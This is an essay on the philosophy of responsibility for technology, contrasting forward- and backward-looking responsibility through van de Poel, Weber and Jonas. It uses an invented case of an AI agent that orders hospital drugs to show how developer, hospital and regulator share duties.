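# Responsibility for technology before and after harm, from Weber and Jonas to AI

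## What it means to be responsible before harm and after it

A person responsible for a technology may have to answer for harm it has already done or prevent harm it could still do. Philosophers call the first backward-looking (or retrospective) responsibility and the second forward-looking (or prospective) responsibility. A court deals with backward-looking responsibility when it awards damages after a bridge collapses, while an engineer who inspects a bridge every spring is carrying out a forward-looking responsibility. Much of the debate over how to govern risky technologies, including AI, is about how the two relate and whether a society can rely on one without the other.

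According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, the word became established in modern European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about governments that answer to the people. John Stuart Mill still used it mainly in that political sense. The German sociologist Max Weber then applied it to individual politicians, who under an "ethic of responsibility" must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Sixty years after Weber, the philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished "formal" responsibility, for deeds one has done, from "substantive" responsibility, towards whatever vulnerable thing is in one's power. Most twentieth-century philosophers had meanwhile turned to free will and to whether people can deserve blame if their acts have natural causes, which kept their attention on deeds already done.

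Everyday speech also uses "responsible" in other senses. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart sorted them in 1968, and Placani and Broadhead (2024), in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, illustrate his scheme with examples. A branch that breaks a window is responsible only in the sense that it caused the damage. A sane adult is responsible in the sense that they can understand rules and follow them. A supermarket's night manager is responsible for getting the shelves filled, and remains so even if a careless clerk drops all the pallets. Responsibility as liability concerns who must pay or be punished. The night manager's responsibility is the forward-looking kind, because it comes with the role before anything has gone wrong.

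### Two definitions

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. A has forward-looking responsibility for X when "A owes it to B to see to it that X", and backward-looking responsibility for X when "it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X". X can be a task, an action, an outcome or an area of authority. The definitions include B because people owe different things to different parties, and these obligations can conflict. For example, someone who buys drugs for a hospital owes it to the patients to keep the drugs in stock and to the finance office to keep spending down.

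In *Responsibility beyond control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) distinguish backward-looking from forward-looking responsibility by the standpoint of the person judging, so grammatical tense does not settle which kind is at issue. Asking about backward-looking responsibility means treating an event as done and beyond changing, even if it is an imagined accident next year. Asking about forward-looking responsibility means treating the event as still open, which an inquiry can do even for a past disaster by asking who, just before it happened, had the job of preventing it.

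Van de Poel and Sand take the meaning of "seeing to it" that X comes about from the political theorist Robert Goodin. The responsible person must make sure that some process is under way that will bring X about, check now and then that it still works, and repair or replace it when it no longer looks likely to succeed. If X comes about by luck while the person pays no attention, nobody has seen to it. A responsibility lets the person choose the means, whereas a duty in the narrow sense requires or forbids a particular act.

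Harm can occur even when someone has fully met a forward-looking responsibility. The director of a bus company, for example, is responsible for passengers' safety on the journey, and so must hire qualified drivers, buy sound vehicles and have mechanics inspect them. Even if the director does all this, a storm or a terrorist attack may kill passengers. Van de Poel and Sand therefore require only that the responsible person be able to bring about the outcome under normal circumstances.

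They add that people sometimes take on a responsibility before they have the means to meet it. Their example is a resident who decides to make the neighbourhood's traffic safe, has no power over speed limits, and runs for the city council to get some. It would be unfair for the neighbours to assign the resident that job, but taking it on voluntarily is reasonable as long as the resident can expect to gain enough control. Blame is different because no one can gain control over what has already happened.

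### An invented case

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions in sequence with little human direction. The agent tracks each ward's drug stock, predicts what will be needed, and places orders with wholesalers. A national regulator has allowed the sale. Some months later, a fault in the agent delays a series of deliveries, an important drug runs out, and several patients suffer lasting harm. The example does not specify where the fault came from or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

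Three parties stand behind the agent. Laws differ from country to country, but morally one could reasonably expect something like this of them:

| | Before release | While hospitals use the agent | After the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the agent on realistic orders, including rare ones; tell buyers where it fails | Watch for late or missing orders; repair or withdraw the agent | Explain the fault and open the records; pay compensation where liable |
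| Hospital | Decide which drugs the agent may order; keep a reserve and someone who can order by hand | Compare orders with deliveries; step in when stocks fall | Treat and inform the patients; explain why staff did or did not notice |
| Regulator | Set the standard for release and examine the evidence | Collect fault reports; demand changes or stop the sale | Investigate, and account for its own decision to allow the sale |

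The forward-looking duties continue after a technology is released, and even after an accident, since somebody must then prevent the next one.

Even people who know a technology well have not settled how to divide such duties. In *The Food Warden*, Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel (2017) put the question to eleven people from industry, government and science, using a hypothetical sensor of engineered bacteria inside meat packaging that would show when the meat had gone off. Participants traced the sensor through six phases, from research through market approval, industry, shops and kitchens to waste disposal, and placed each safety problem in one or more of them. Then they considered a catastrophe and voted on who was responsible. The organisers concluded that designers could not deal with every safety problem during research and development, and that both near and distant causes must be considered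 after an accident. With so few participants, and none from consumer groups, the exercise cannot show how responsibility should be divided in general, but it does count against the idea that a careful design team can relieve everyone involved later of responsibility for safety.

### Accountability, blameworthiness and liability

Van de Poel's formula for backward-looking responsibility uses the word "responsible" on both sides, so it would be circular on its own. It gets its meaning from the different things that holding someone responsible can involve, three of which matter most for technology.

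Accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct, whether or not one turns out to be at fault. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who slaps another person in the face during a conversation. The victim is justified in asking why, as long as they reasonably suspect that the person was in control. If the person answers that a medical condition causes them to have sudden seizures, blame would be inappropriate, but the question was still fair.

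Blameworthiness is a harsher judgment, that the person did wrong and has no valid excuse. Liability, in law, is a duty to pay for harm or to undergo punishment, and a person can be liable without being to blame. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. The customer could have avoided the risk only by staying out of the shop, and few people would call the accident a moral failing. Many still think the customer owes the shopkeeper something, because otherwise the shopkeeper, who did nothing, bears the whole loss. Strict liability applies this idea in law by making someone pay without proof of fault. The legal philosopher Michael Moore's approach implies that strict liability is illegitimate, because he wants legal responsibility to follow moral responsibility. Arthur Ripstein's theory, which requires fairness to victims as well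 as culprits, leaves more room for it.

Philosophers differ over details, but the usual conditions for blaming someone for a harm are these:

- Agency: the party can understand reasons and act on them. An organised body such as a hospital may qualify, since it can decide on policies and give an account of them.
- Causal contribution: something the party did, or failed to do, helped to bring the harm about.
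- Knowledge: the party knew that harm might follow, or could have foreseen it.
- Control: the party acted freely, without coercion or some irresistible force.
- Wrongdoing: the party broke a norm that applied to it.

Van de Poel applies the conditions in two stages. Agency, a causal link and a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing are enough to demand an account from someone, who then bears the burden of proof. That person can reply that they lacked knowledge or control. These are the two classic excuses of ignorance ("I could not have known") and compulsion ("I had no choice"), which both go back to Aristotle. If neither excuse holds, the person is blameworthy as well as accountable.

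In the hospital case, the patients' families may demand an account from the developer as soon as they have grounds to suspect its product and its conduct. The developer might reply that the fault arose from a combination of orders that no reasonable test would have included. The hospital's pharmacist might reply that management had removed the option of ordering by hand. Even if both replies are true, the families could still have a claim to compensation under a strict liability rule. If every party has a good excuse, philosophers call the case a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

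### Two meanings of "consequentialist"

Writers on technology sometimes describe holding people to account after the event as "consequentialist". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) uses the word this way when discussing whether scientists and innovators should answer for the consequences of their past actions. In moral philosophy, however, consequentialism is the theory that an act is right or wrong according to its consequences alone. Part of the theory's appeal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, is the thought that nobody can change the past, so only the future is worth worrying about.

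Consequentialism therefore looks forward when it guides a choice. A consequentialist regulator deciding whether to allow the ordering agent would estimate and compare the shortages it would prevent and those it would cause. A judge who punishes a negligent developer because the developer deserves it also holds someone to account for an outcome, but not on consequentialist grounds. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart did defend blame and punishment on consequentialist grounds, arguing that they are deserved only so far as they encourage people to do better. Most philosophers have found that unsatisfying and have looked for a justification in what the culprit deserves.

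Consequentialism can also judge an act separately from the person who did it. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies in a freak crash. Consequentialists who count actual results must say that Alice acted wrongly, though some add that she is not to blame because she could not have foreseen the crash. Others count only foreseeable results and say she did nothing wrong. On this second view, Bob does act wrongly when he fails to notice that the meat in some children's hamburgers is rotten, because a little attention would have revealed it. A developer whose careful tests missed a freak fault is like Alice, while one that never opened its own error log is like Bob.

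The dispute about responsibility for technology is about whether responsibility means answering for harm or preventing it. People on either side may accept or reject consequentialism as a moral theory, so the word "consequentialism" is best kept for that theory. "Forward-looking" can also be confusing, because some philosophers apply it to theories that justify blame by its good effects, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* notes. Such blame still responds to something already done, so it is backward-looking in van de Poel's sense.

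### How the two kinds connect and come apart

The simplest link between responsibility before harm and after it is that people can be blamed for neglecting their tasks. A captain is responsible for the ship's safety, so people expect the captain to answer for a wreck, on the assumption that more care might have prevented it. Van de Poel distinguishes this basis for accountability from the breach of a specific duty, which requires different proof.

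Suppose the developer had undertaken to see to it that orders arrived on time, but let its monitoring lapse, and deliveries failed. On van de Poel's account, the families need only a weak causal link to call the developer to account; they do not have to show that proper monitoring would have caught this particular fault. Now suppose that a hospital technician's single duty was never to switch off the low-stock alarm, and the technician switched it off. Here the critic must show that the silent alarm contributed to the shortage, because the technician's duty covered only the alarm, not deliveries. This difference matters in practice for complex software, where it may be very hard to establish what would have happened if someone had kept watch. Giving a party forward-looking responsibility makes it easier to call that party to account later, though it can still offer excuses.

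A person can be blameworthy without such an assignment. A stranger who breaks into the agent and scrambles its orders has no job in the supply of medicines and never owed anyone a reliable delivery, but is still blameworthy for breaking the ordinary rule against harming people.

The developer can also fail in its responsibility before harm without any harm following. If it lets its monitoring lapse for two years and, by luck, no patient is harmed, there is no injury for anyone to answer for. But it has still failed the hospitals, which paid for supervision they did not get and can demand an explanation for the lapse. A system that acts only on injuries would miss this failure, while an inspector who checked the monitoring records would find it.

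Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties fail at once. Van de Poel and Sand discuss a case from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. Each person can truthfully say that the lake would have been poisoned anyway, so under a strict test of control none of them would be responsible. Van de Poel and Sand think that result is wrong and propose a weaker test, which a person meets if their dose would have made the difference in some possible situation. They concede that this test may be too weak in other cases. The developer, the hospital and the regulator would be in the same position as the three people if each had skipped a check and any two omissions were enough to leave the ward without the drug. Each could then truthfully say that it would have happened anyway,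 but that would be a poor defence.

Parties may also disagree about what they owed in the first place. The developer may have thought that watching deliveries was the hospital's job, while the hospital may have thought that the product it bought would do this. Their quarrel about blame after the accident would then come from never having settled the forward-looking question of who was responsible for watching deliveries.

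The two kinds of responsibility are also linked because blame after an event presupposes an earlier opportunity to prevent it. Roth (2020), in *Collective Responsibility and Entitlement to Collective Reasons for Action*, calls this link "look-back-look-ahead": nobody is to blame for something if they were never in a position where they could reasonably act on the reasons for preventing it. For example, a farmer with no means of irrigation is not to blame for losing crops to a sudden, unforeseeable drought.

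New technologies strain this tie because the people who use them often cannot tell what they ought to prevent. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination by genetically modified crops, considers a farmer who plants such a crop before anyone knows that it is harmful. This lack of knowledge makes it hard to judge afterwards whether the farmer could have foreseen the harm, did anything wrong, or even caused the harm. But people are sometimes to blame for not knowing, and Roth notes that such culpable ignorance complicates the look-back-look-ahead principle. If an ordinary trial on one ward would have exposed the fault in the ordering agent, a developer that chose not to run the trial cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

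## Weber: answering for the foreseeable results of action

Max Weber introduced the ethic of responsibility in a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919. Germany had just lost the First World War, the Kaiser had fled, and a revolutionary government ruled Bavaria. A student association had invited Weber to speak about politics as a *Beruf*, a German word that means both a profession and a calling (Knoll, 2019, *Max Weber on Politics, Reason, and the Clash of Values*). Weber published the text that summer and died in 1920 without expanding on the few pages about ethics near its end. *Revisiting Max Weber's Ethic of Responsibility* (de Villiers, 2018) gives this as one reason scholars read those pages so differently.

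Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) is mostly sociology. He defines the state as a community that successfully claims the sole right to use physical force within a territory. People in politics compete for a share of that power, whatever they want it for. Because their decisions can get people killed, Weber doubts that the same commandments could govern both politics and a person's dealings with a spouse or a greengrocer.

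Weber asks what kind of person should be allowed to put a hand on "the wheel of history", and names three qualities: passion, a feeling of responsibility and a sense of proportion. By passion he means devotion to a cause, as opposed to the empty excitement he saw in many of the revolution's intellectuals. A feeling of responsibility towards that cause must guide the politician's actions. A sense of proportion is the ability to take in the facts calmly and keep some distance from events, other people and oneself. He considers vanity the great danger, because politicians who want admiration start to care about the impression they make and take the outcome lightly. The cause may be national, religious or humanitarian. Weber does not prescribe one, and he regards the choice as a matter of faith.

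### The search for the guilty party

Before introducing his two ethics, Weber attacks the use of moral arguments to justify oneself after the event, which he finds undignified. A man who leaves one woman for another tells himself that the first did not deserve his love, and the victor in a war claims that he won because he was right.

Weber thinks the quarrel over who caused the war is just as undignified. He compares people who hunt for the "guilty one" to old women, and says the structure of society produced the war. A self-controlled nation that had lost would admit defeat to the enemy, declare the matter over, and discuss both what should follow from the interests at stake and the "responsibility towards the future", which he thinks falls most heavily on the victor.

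Weber calls questions of past guilt "politically sterile" because he thinks politics cannot settle them. A nation forgives damage to its interests but not to its honour, so accusations prolong hatred, and every document that surfaces decades later revives it. The victor also wants the largest possible moral and material profit from the argument, while some of the defeated hope to get better terms by confessing.

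Later in the lecture, Weber discusses Germans who had published documents incriminating their own country because they believed truthfulness required it. He expects one-sided publication to stir up passions and obscure the truth. He says only a methodical investigation by people on neither side could do any good.

In the war-guilt passage, Weber objects to parties to the dispute using guilt as a weapon or a bargaining chip, but he does not reject backward-looking responsibility altogether. He assigns some himself. He argues that a peace without gains for anyone would have discredited war for a long time, and he blames the loss of that chance on behaviour that had made Germany unable to resist. He also calls the hunt for culprits "politically guilty", if there is such a thing.

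*In search of an appropriate contemporary approach in Christian ethics* (de Villiers, 2015) points out that Weber was a German nationalist. Weber was addressing Germans while the Allies were meeting in Paris to settle the peace, and leaving guilt aside would have suited his country. A company whose product has injured someone may have a similar motive for saying that it would rather look to the future. In the invented case of the AI agent that orders hospital drugs, Weber's argument has some force against a row in parliament in which each party blames the other for the shortage, but little against an independent inquiry into why the deliveries failed, because the hospitals need its findings to prevent the next shortage.

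### The two ethics

Weber then says that all ethically oriented conduct can follow one of two opposed maxims. Under an ethic of conviction, people do what their principle requires and leave the result to God. Under an ethic of responsibility, they must "give an account of the foreseeable results" of what they do. The common English translation calls the ethic of conviction an "ethic of ultimate ends". *Levinas and Max Weber on being called for politics*, a chapter comparing Weber with the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, criticises this wording because "ends" can suggest outcomes, which this ethic disregards.

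Weber's model of an ethic of conviction is the Sermon on the Mount, which tells its followers to turn the other cheek without asking what right the other person had to strike. In Weber's view, a saint can live that way with dignity, but a politician who does not resist evil by force is responsible for its victory. Politicians therefore answer for what they fail to do as well as for what they do.

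Weber also gives the example of a syndicalist, a revolutionary who relies on trade unions and strikes to overthrow capitalism. Even proof that his action will strengthen the reactionaries and increase the oppression of his own class will make no impression on him. He feels responsible only for keeping the flame of protest alive. If things turn out badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or the God who made them stupid.

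Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility takes ordinary human failings into account and has no right to assume that people are good. He accepts responsibility for the results of his actions, as far as he could foresee them, and does not shift it onto others. He therefore also answers for other people's predictable mistakes. If the developer of the ordering agent knows that busy pharmacists soon stop checking a machine that is usually right, it cannot blame a shortage on their carelessness alone.

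Weber does not think that people of conviction are simply irresponsible, or that responsible people have no principles. He also says that good ends often require morally doubtful or dangerous means, and that neither ethic, nor any other, can determine when, or how far, the end justifies them.

Weber's main example is the revolutionary socialists of the Zimmerwald movement. He says that during the war they would have chosen several more years of fighting followed by a revolution over immediate peace without one. Weber expected such a revolution to produce only another bourgeois economy, without the feudal remnants, and thought that even a committed socialist might refuse to prolong the war for that.

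A consistent follower of an ethic of conviction would have to reject every morally dangerous means. But Weber observes that people who have just preached love against violence often call for one last act of violence to end all violence. German officers had made the same promise to their soldiers before every offensive. An ethic of responsibility permits dangerous means but provides no rule for deciding when good results justify them. On Weber's view, AI developers who justify building something dangerous by the results they expect would have to answer for those results, but they could not use his ethic to determine whether the results justify the danger.

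Near the end Weber says that nobody can prescribe which of the two ethics another person should follow, or when. He suspects that nine out of ten of the conviction politicians around him are windbags. But he finds it immensely moving when a mature person who truly feels responsible for the consequences, and acts accordingly, reaches a point where he says, in words traditionally attributed to Martin Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." An example might be a minister who has weighed every alternative and still refuses to order torture, knowing that the refusal may cost lives. Weber says that the two ethics complete each other in such a person, and that a calling for politics requires both.

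### Before the act and after it

Weber's ethic combines forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Before acting, the politician must work out what is likely to happen, including side effects and what other people will do. Afterwards, he must accept the foreseeable results as his own.

Not all scholars give these two tasks equal weight. In his 2015 article, de Villiers wrote that Weber was mainly concerned with who must do what to ensure a good outcome. In his 2018 book, he described the politician's responsibility as both retrospective and prospective. The later view fits the text better, since people account for results after they occur. The two tasks also support each other. People who expect to answer for an outcome have a reason to think about it carefully beforehand, and what they could have foreseen limits what they must answer for.

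Weber says much less about what happens after a bad result. Van de Poel's definition of responsibility includes a person to whom it is owed, but Weber does not say in his pages on ethics who may question the politician or penalize him. That leaves the politician to judge himself. A company could sincerely adopt this attitude, announce that it took full responsibility for a failure, and still refuse to open its records.

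De Villiers also calls the ethic elitist and somewhat authoritarian, because it is meant for political leaders. Weber expects civil servants to carry out their leaders' decisions meticulously, even against their own convictions. This would be a poor rule for a technology company, where an engineer may notice a danger long before the directors do.

Scholars disagree about whether the ethic applies outside politics. Weber develops it in a discussion of power and violence, yet he introduces the two maxims as guides for all ethical conduct. According to de Villiers, the German philosopher Wolfgang Wieland thinks it suits applied ethics in general, while other scholars confine it to politics. *Levinas and Max Weber on being called for politics* supports the wider use, arguing that people in every field must compare their principles with the means available to them. The wider use seems reasonable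 for technology, because a developer's choices can affect thousands of people who had no part in making them.

### Was Weber a consequentialist?

Knoll, in a clear version of the common reading, says that Weber's ethic of responsibility is a form of consequentialism that counts only foreseeable results. The ethic of conviction would then be deontological, meaning that it holds certain acts right or wrong whatever follows from them. The philosopher Hans Lenk and the Weber scholar Lothar Waas classify the two ethics in much the same way.

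The history of the terms partly supports this reading. Before Weber's lecture, German writers had contrasted the ethic of conviction with an "ethic of success". The philosopher Paul Hensel did so in 1903, and gave Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, as an example of the latter. Weber used the phrase "ethic of success" in 1906, and Knoll thinks he later turned it into the "ethic of responsibility".

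But a consequentialist could hardly accept some of what Weber says in the lecture. Weber denies that any ethics contains a rule for deciding when a good end justifies a bad means. Consequentialists have such a rule, though it may be difficult to apply. They hold that the end justifies the means when the overall results are better than those of any alternative. Weber also warns that people who use violence in politics endanger the salvation of their souls, even if they follow an ethic of responsibility. For a consequentialist, a politician who chose the best available outcome has done nothing wrong. Knoll himself says that Weber's politician will in all likelihood become entangled in guilt, which is hard to reconcile with his own classification.

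A consequentialist also needs to know which results are good, and Weber leaves this to each politician's faith. De Villiers therefore describes the ethic of responsibility as a "second-level" approach, which guides how politicians choose among values and act on them with care but does not supply the values. His most serious objection is that it would let a politician adopt any ultimate value, even an extreme nationalist or racist one. The objection is fair, and it shows how much Weber differs from a utilitarian, who would insist that everyone's happiness counts.

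Knoll treats Weber's "Here I stand" as a very rare situation in which the two ethics clash within one person. He is arguing against Hans Henrik Bruun, who believes that Weber's true ethic of politics is a "responsible ethic of conviction". But Weber says that anyone who is not "spiritually dead" could end up in that situation, so he can hardly have seen it as a mere oddity. A consequentialist would approve of the minister's refusal only if refusing had the better results, and Weber adds no such condition. He requires politicians to consider consequences and answer for them, but he does not hold that consequences alone make an act right.

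### Does one ethic come first?

Weber calls the two ethics irreconcilable but says a few pages later that they complete each other. Many commentators deal with this by giving priority to responsibility. Pellizzoni (2018) describes and rejects several such attempts in *Responsibility and ultimate ends in the age of the unforeseeable*.

The German sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter argues that Weber's lecture makes sense only if Weber is downgrading the ethic of conviction, because political decisions in a modern society must respect limits that science sets. On this view, if scientists can show that a policy will defeat its own purpose, a politician's strong belief in it is no reason to continue.

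Brubaker, in *The Limits of Rationality*, stresses Weber's ambivalence about the modern faith in reason, but he too treats responsibility as the more complete ethic. According to Pellizzoni, Brubaker sees it as joining two kinds of reasoning. A politician's values determine the ends and how important they are. The politician then uses knowledge of cause and effect to identify the means and the likely side effects, and compares these with the importance of the end.

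This describes most responsible decisions well. A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the ordering agent would have to care about patients, know something about the agent's failures, and compare its benefits with its risks. But it does not explain the minister who refuses to order torture whatever the consequences. Pellizzoni objects that someone willing to weigh a principle against the consequences of following it no longer holds it unconditionally, and unconditional commitment is central to the ethic of conviction.

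The political theorist Shalini Satkunanandan (2014) denies that the ethic of responsibility reduces to calculation. She starts from Weber's description of the person of conviction as a "cosmic-ethical rationalist", someone who believes that the world has a rational moral order. She argues that this person is the one who calculates, because they expect good acts to have good results. In her view, responsible politicians know that good acts can have terrible results, so they must hold to some principle that they cannot justify further. Pellizzoni replies that this stretches the word "calculation". For Weber, it means weighing ends, means and side effects, as a business does with money, and the syndicalist, his example of a person of conviction, does not do this.

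Pellizzoni is right about the word, but that does not refute Satkunanandan's point about the responsible politician. Weber concludes that politicians need a cause they believe in because the final result of political action regularly bears little relation to its original purpose. If careful calculation were enough, they would not need a cause for that reason.

Pellizzoni leaves the tension unresolved. He thinks Weber was describing a conflict that politicians face every day and offered them no way out. The text supports him in that it contains no formula, but it does suggest an order. Weber's mature politician first takes the consequences seriously and only then, if at all, says that he can do no other. Weber suspects that people who begin with their principles and never consider the consequences are windbags.

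### Results nobody can foresee

Weber expects politicians to answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, but new technologies often have effects that nobody can predict. Pellizzoni argues that this makes the case for acting on principle stronger today than Weber's readers usually allow.

He begins by asking how it could be rational to act on principle without regard to results. A rational syndicalist who could work out which actions would lead to a just society would take them, and would then be following an ethic of responsibility. Acting to set an example makes sense only when he cannot work this out. Weber had written elsewhere that the more unconditionally people devote themselves to a value, the less they consider the consequences. Pellizzoni reverses this, arguing that the less people can assess the consequences, the more a principle may guide what they do.

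He finds support in economics. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and John Maynard Keynes examined similar limits the same year. Under uncertainty, even a businessman who wants only profit has to rely partly on assumptions he cannot check.

Pellizzoni then argues that technology has made such situations more common. Some technologies can be fully tested only by using them. No experiment can show that a store for radioactive waste will survive thousands of years of geological change, war and forgetting. A company can learn from field trials whether a genetically modified crop withstands bad weather, but not how it will interact with every other organism in the open environment. Nobody could predict the exact effects of spraying sulphates into the stratosphere to cool the planet, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

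People who act on principle under such uncertainty may become more careful or less so. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about consumers who refuse to buy clothes from sweatshops. They cannot be sure that a boycott will improve conditions, and the workers may lose their jobs, but they act on their commitment. An innovator, by contrast, can point to a noble aim such as ending hunger and treat unexpected damage as nobody's fault. Pellizzoni fears that this excuse is spreading as technology becomes more complex. The sociologist Ulrich Beck called the result "organised irresponsibility", a system in which everyone regularly escapes blame.

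Pellizzoni shows that Weber's ethic cannot govern new technology by itself, because it doesn't make people responsible for harms that nobody could have foreseen. They are still responsible for harms they failed to foresee through carelessness, since those harms were foreseeable. The political theorist Nick O'Donovan, whom Pellizzoni discusses, extends a leader's responsibility to whatever scientific inquiry could have revealed at the time, but no further.

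Pellizzoni's argument is weaker as an interpretation of Weber. The syndicalist in Weber's lecture has just been shown that his action will hurt his own class, and he carries on regardless. Weber's person of conviction ignores known consequences as well as unknown ones. Pellizzoni could reply that he is explaining when this ethic is reasonable, whatever its followers do. That is a useful question, but the syndicalist would then be following the ethic when it is not reasonable.

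It is also doubtful that the innovator's excuse, "We could not have foreseen this," belongs to the ethic of conviction, because it appeals to the limit that Weber built into the ethic of responsibility. A promise such as "This crop will end hunger" is also a forecast of results. A company that says both claims credit for the results it predicted while disowning results it did not predict. If it knows too little about the crop to be blamed for the harm, it may also know too little to promise the benefit.

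People can often foresee that there will be surprises, even if they cannot tell what the surprises will be. The developer of the ordering agent may not know which combination of orders will cause errors, but can be fairly sure that some combination will. The developer is therefore answerable if it sells the agent without any means of detecting late deliveries, or tells hospitals that they no longer need a reserve of drugs. Weber thought that political action regularly misses its purpose, so he would hardly have accepted surprise as an excuse from a politician.

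This reply works less well where people had no hint of what they did not know, or where the damage could be so great that no reserve or repair would help. Hans Jonas had damage on that scale in mind when he extended responsibility to the distant future. Pellizzoni is right that principles should again guide decisions in such cases, but people cannot work out which principle to follow from the fact that they are uncertain. A person could hold either "do not gamble with other people's lives" or "feed the hungry if you can" without any forecast, and the two may lead to opposite decisions about whether to plant an untested crop.

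## Jonas: a duty that grows with power

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) offered a principle for decisions whose results nobody can foresee: people must never use technology in ways that put humanity's future existence at risk. Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher and former student of Martin Heidegger, emigrated to Palestine after the Nazis took away Jews' civil freedoms, and later taught at the New School for Social Research in New York. He set out his argument in a lecture to scholars of religion in Los Angeles, published as *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). A German book followed in 1979, and its English edition, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in 1984.

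Theis (2019) observes in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* that the book became a standard work for the German environmental movement, which read it selectively. Jonas thought it succeeded because many people already felt that humanity might be gambling with its own existence, not because of its philosophical foundations. His account of technology could be right even if those foundations are weak, so it makes sense to examine the two separately.

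### What older ethics took for granted

Jonas begins his lecture with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. In the chorus, people cross stormy seas, catch fish in nets and plough the earth year after year, yet the earth remains "unwearied". Jonas infers that the Greeks did not believe people could do nature lasting harm. Farmers and sailors needed only skill to deal with it, and moral questions arose inside the city, where people dealt with one another.

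He thinks later ethics kept to this picture. "Love thy neighbour as thyself" and Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means both concern people who are alive at the same time and can affect each other. Moralists also took human nature as fixed, so they thought they could work out once and for all what was good for people. They expected the good or harm in an act to appear soon, and left its later effects to chance or providence. If an act was well meant, well considered and well performed, nobody held the person responsible for later effects they didn't intend.

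This kind of ethics requires little expert knowledge. Kant thought the most ordinary mind could tell what was right without the help of science. Aristotle required more experience and judgment, but only about the situation at hand. Someone who finds a purse in the street doesn't need a forecast to know they should return it.

Jonas exaggerates the break with earlier ethics. Chernilo (2017) points out in *Debating Humanity* that Kant called it a crime against human nature to prevent later generations from making their own decisions. But Kant was worried about their freedom and assumed they would exist. Jonas is therefore more plausible when he claims that earlier moralists did not treat humanity's existence as something people had to secure than when he claims that they thought only of their contemporaries.

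### What technology changes

In Jonas's view, people discovered that nature was vulnerable only after they had damaged it. The effects of modern technology reach across the planet and far into the future, accumulate, and are often irreversible. One car journey does no measurable harm to the climate, for example, but billions over a century do. Because the effects accumulate, each generation starts from a situation its predecessors never faced, so past experience is a poor guide.

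Jonas doubts that people will stop of their own accord. According to Theis, he thinks competition, population growth, the hope of an ever better life, and the wish to rule and control keep technology advancing. Any new technique also spreads quickly around the world. In the lecture, Jonas adds that success is a trap, because the artificial environment people have built needs constant management and further invention. This rewards the inventive side of human nature at the expense of its other sides.

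People have also begun to apply technology to themselves. Jonas discusses drugs that would greatly slow ageing. If everyone took them, births would have to fall, and the world would have many old people and few children. He wonders whether humanity would lose something that experience cannot replace, because only newcomers see the world for the first time. He also asks whether schools should give children drugs to make them want to learn, and whether anyone has the right to redesign the genes of people not yet born. He does not decide whether longer lives would be good, though he admits to a bias. He argues that older ethics gives no help with such choices because it treated lifespan and human nature as fixed.

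Jonas argues that because actions now reach so far, people have a duty to investigate their effects as thoroughly as the scale of the action demands. But he does not think they can fully succeed, because they know more about how to build something than about what it will do. He therefore makes admitting ignorance part of the duty to know. If a government has studied a technology as well as it can and still cannot tell where it leads, it should treat that ignorance as a reason for restraint.

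Ignorance can be an excuse after an accident, but on this view it counts against going ahead beforehand. Anyone who recognised their ignorance and went ahead anyway has a weaker excuse later. Jonas's rule for acting on this, which he calls the heuristics of fear, is to give more weight to the worse forecast when everything is at stake.

### The new imperative

Jonas states his principle in four ways. The first is that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". The negative version is that those effects should not destroy the future possibility of such life. A simpler version is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." The most general is that people should include "the future wholeness of Man" among the things they intend when they make a choice today.

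Jonas models the wording on Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on a rule that they could want everyone to follow. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails Kant's test, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working.

Jonas objects that this test cannot protect the future. If one generation decided to live in luxury and leave nothing for later ones, everyone alive could follow that rule without contradicting themselves. Sacrificing the present for the future involves no contradiction either, so people cannot choose between the two by logic alone.

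The two imperatives also apply to different things. Kant asks an individual to imagine that everyone acts the same way, whether or not anyone will. Jonas is concerned with what large numbers of people are actually doing together and what will result, so he addresses his imperative mainly to public policy. One family's choice of heating will not decide whether humanity survives, but a country's energy policy might affect whether it does.

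Chernilo thinks Jonas remained closer to Kant than he wanted to admit, because Jonas wants to preserve future people's ability to make laws for themselves. This is partly right. Both philosophers state a general and unconditional rule, and both value people's capacity to govern their own conduct. But applying Jonas's test, unlike Kant's, requires some knowledge of an action's results.

Jonas's principle is about results, but that does not make it consequentialist. He says that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness permanently outweighs happiness, and even if immorality outweighs morality. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, could not agree, because they would have a reason to let life end painlessly if it were certain to contain more misery than joy forever.

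Jonas and a utilitarian would disagree about happy futures too. Jonas worries about methods that produce contentment by stimulating the brain directly, whatever is happening in the person's life. A utilitarian might approve of a population that scientists kept docile and cheerful in this way, but Jonas would deny that it was living a genuine human life. His imperative therefore depends heavily on the word "genuine", and Theis complains that Jonas never says exactly what it means or who has the authority to decide.

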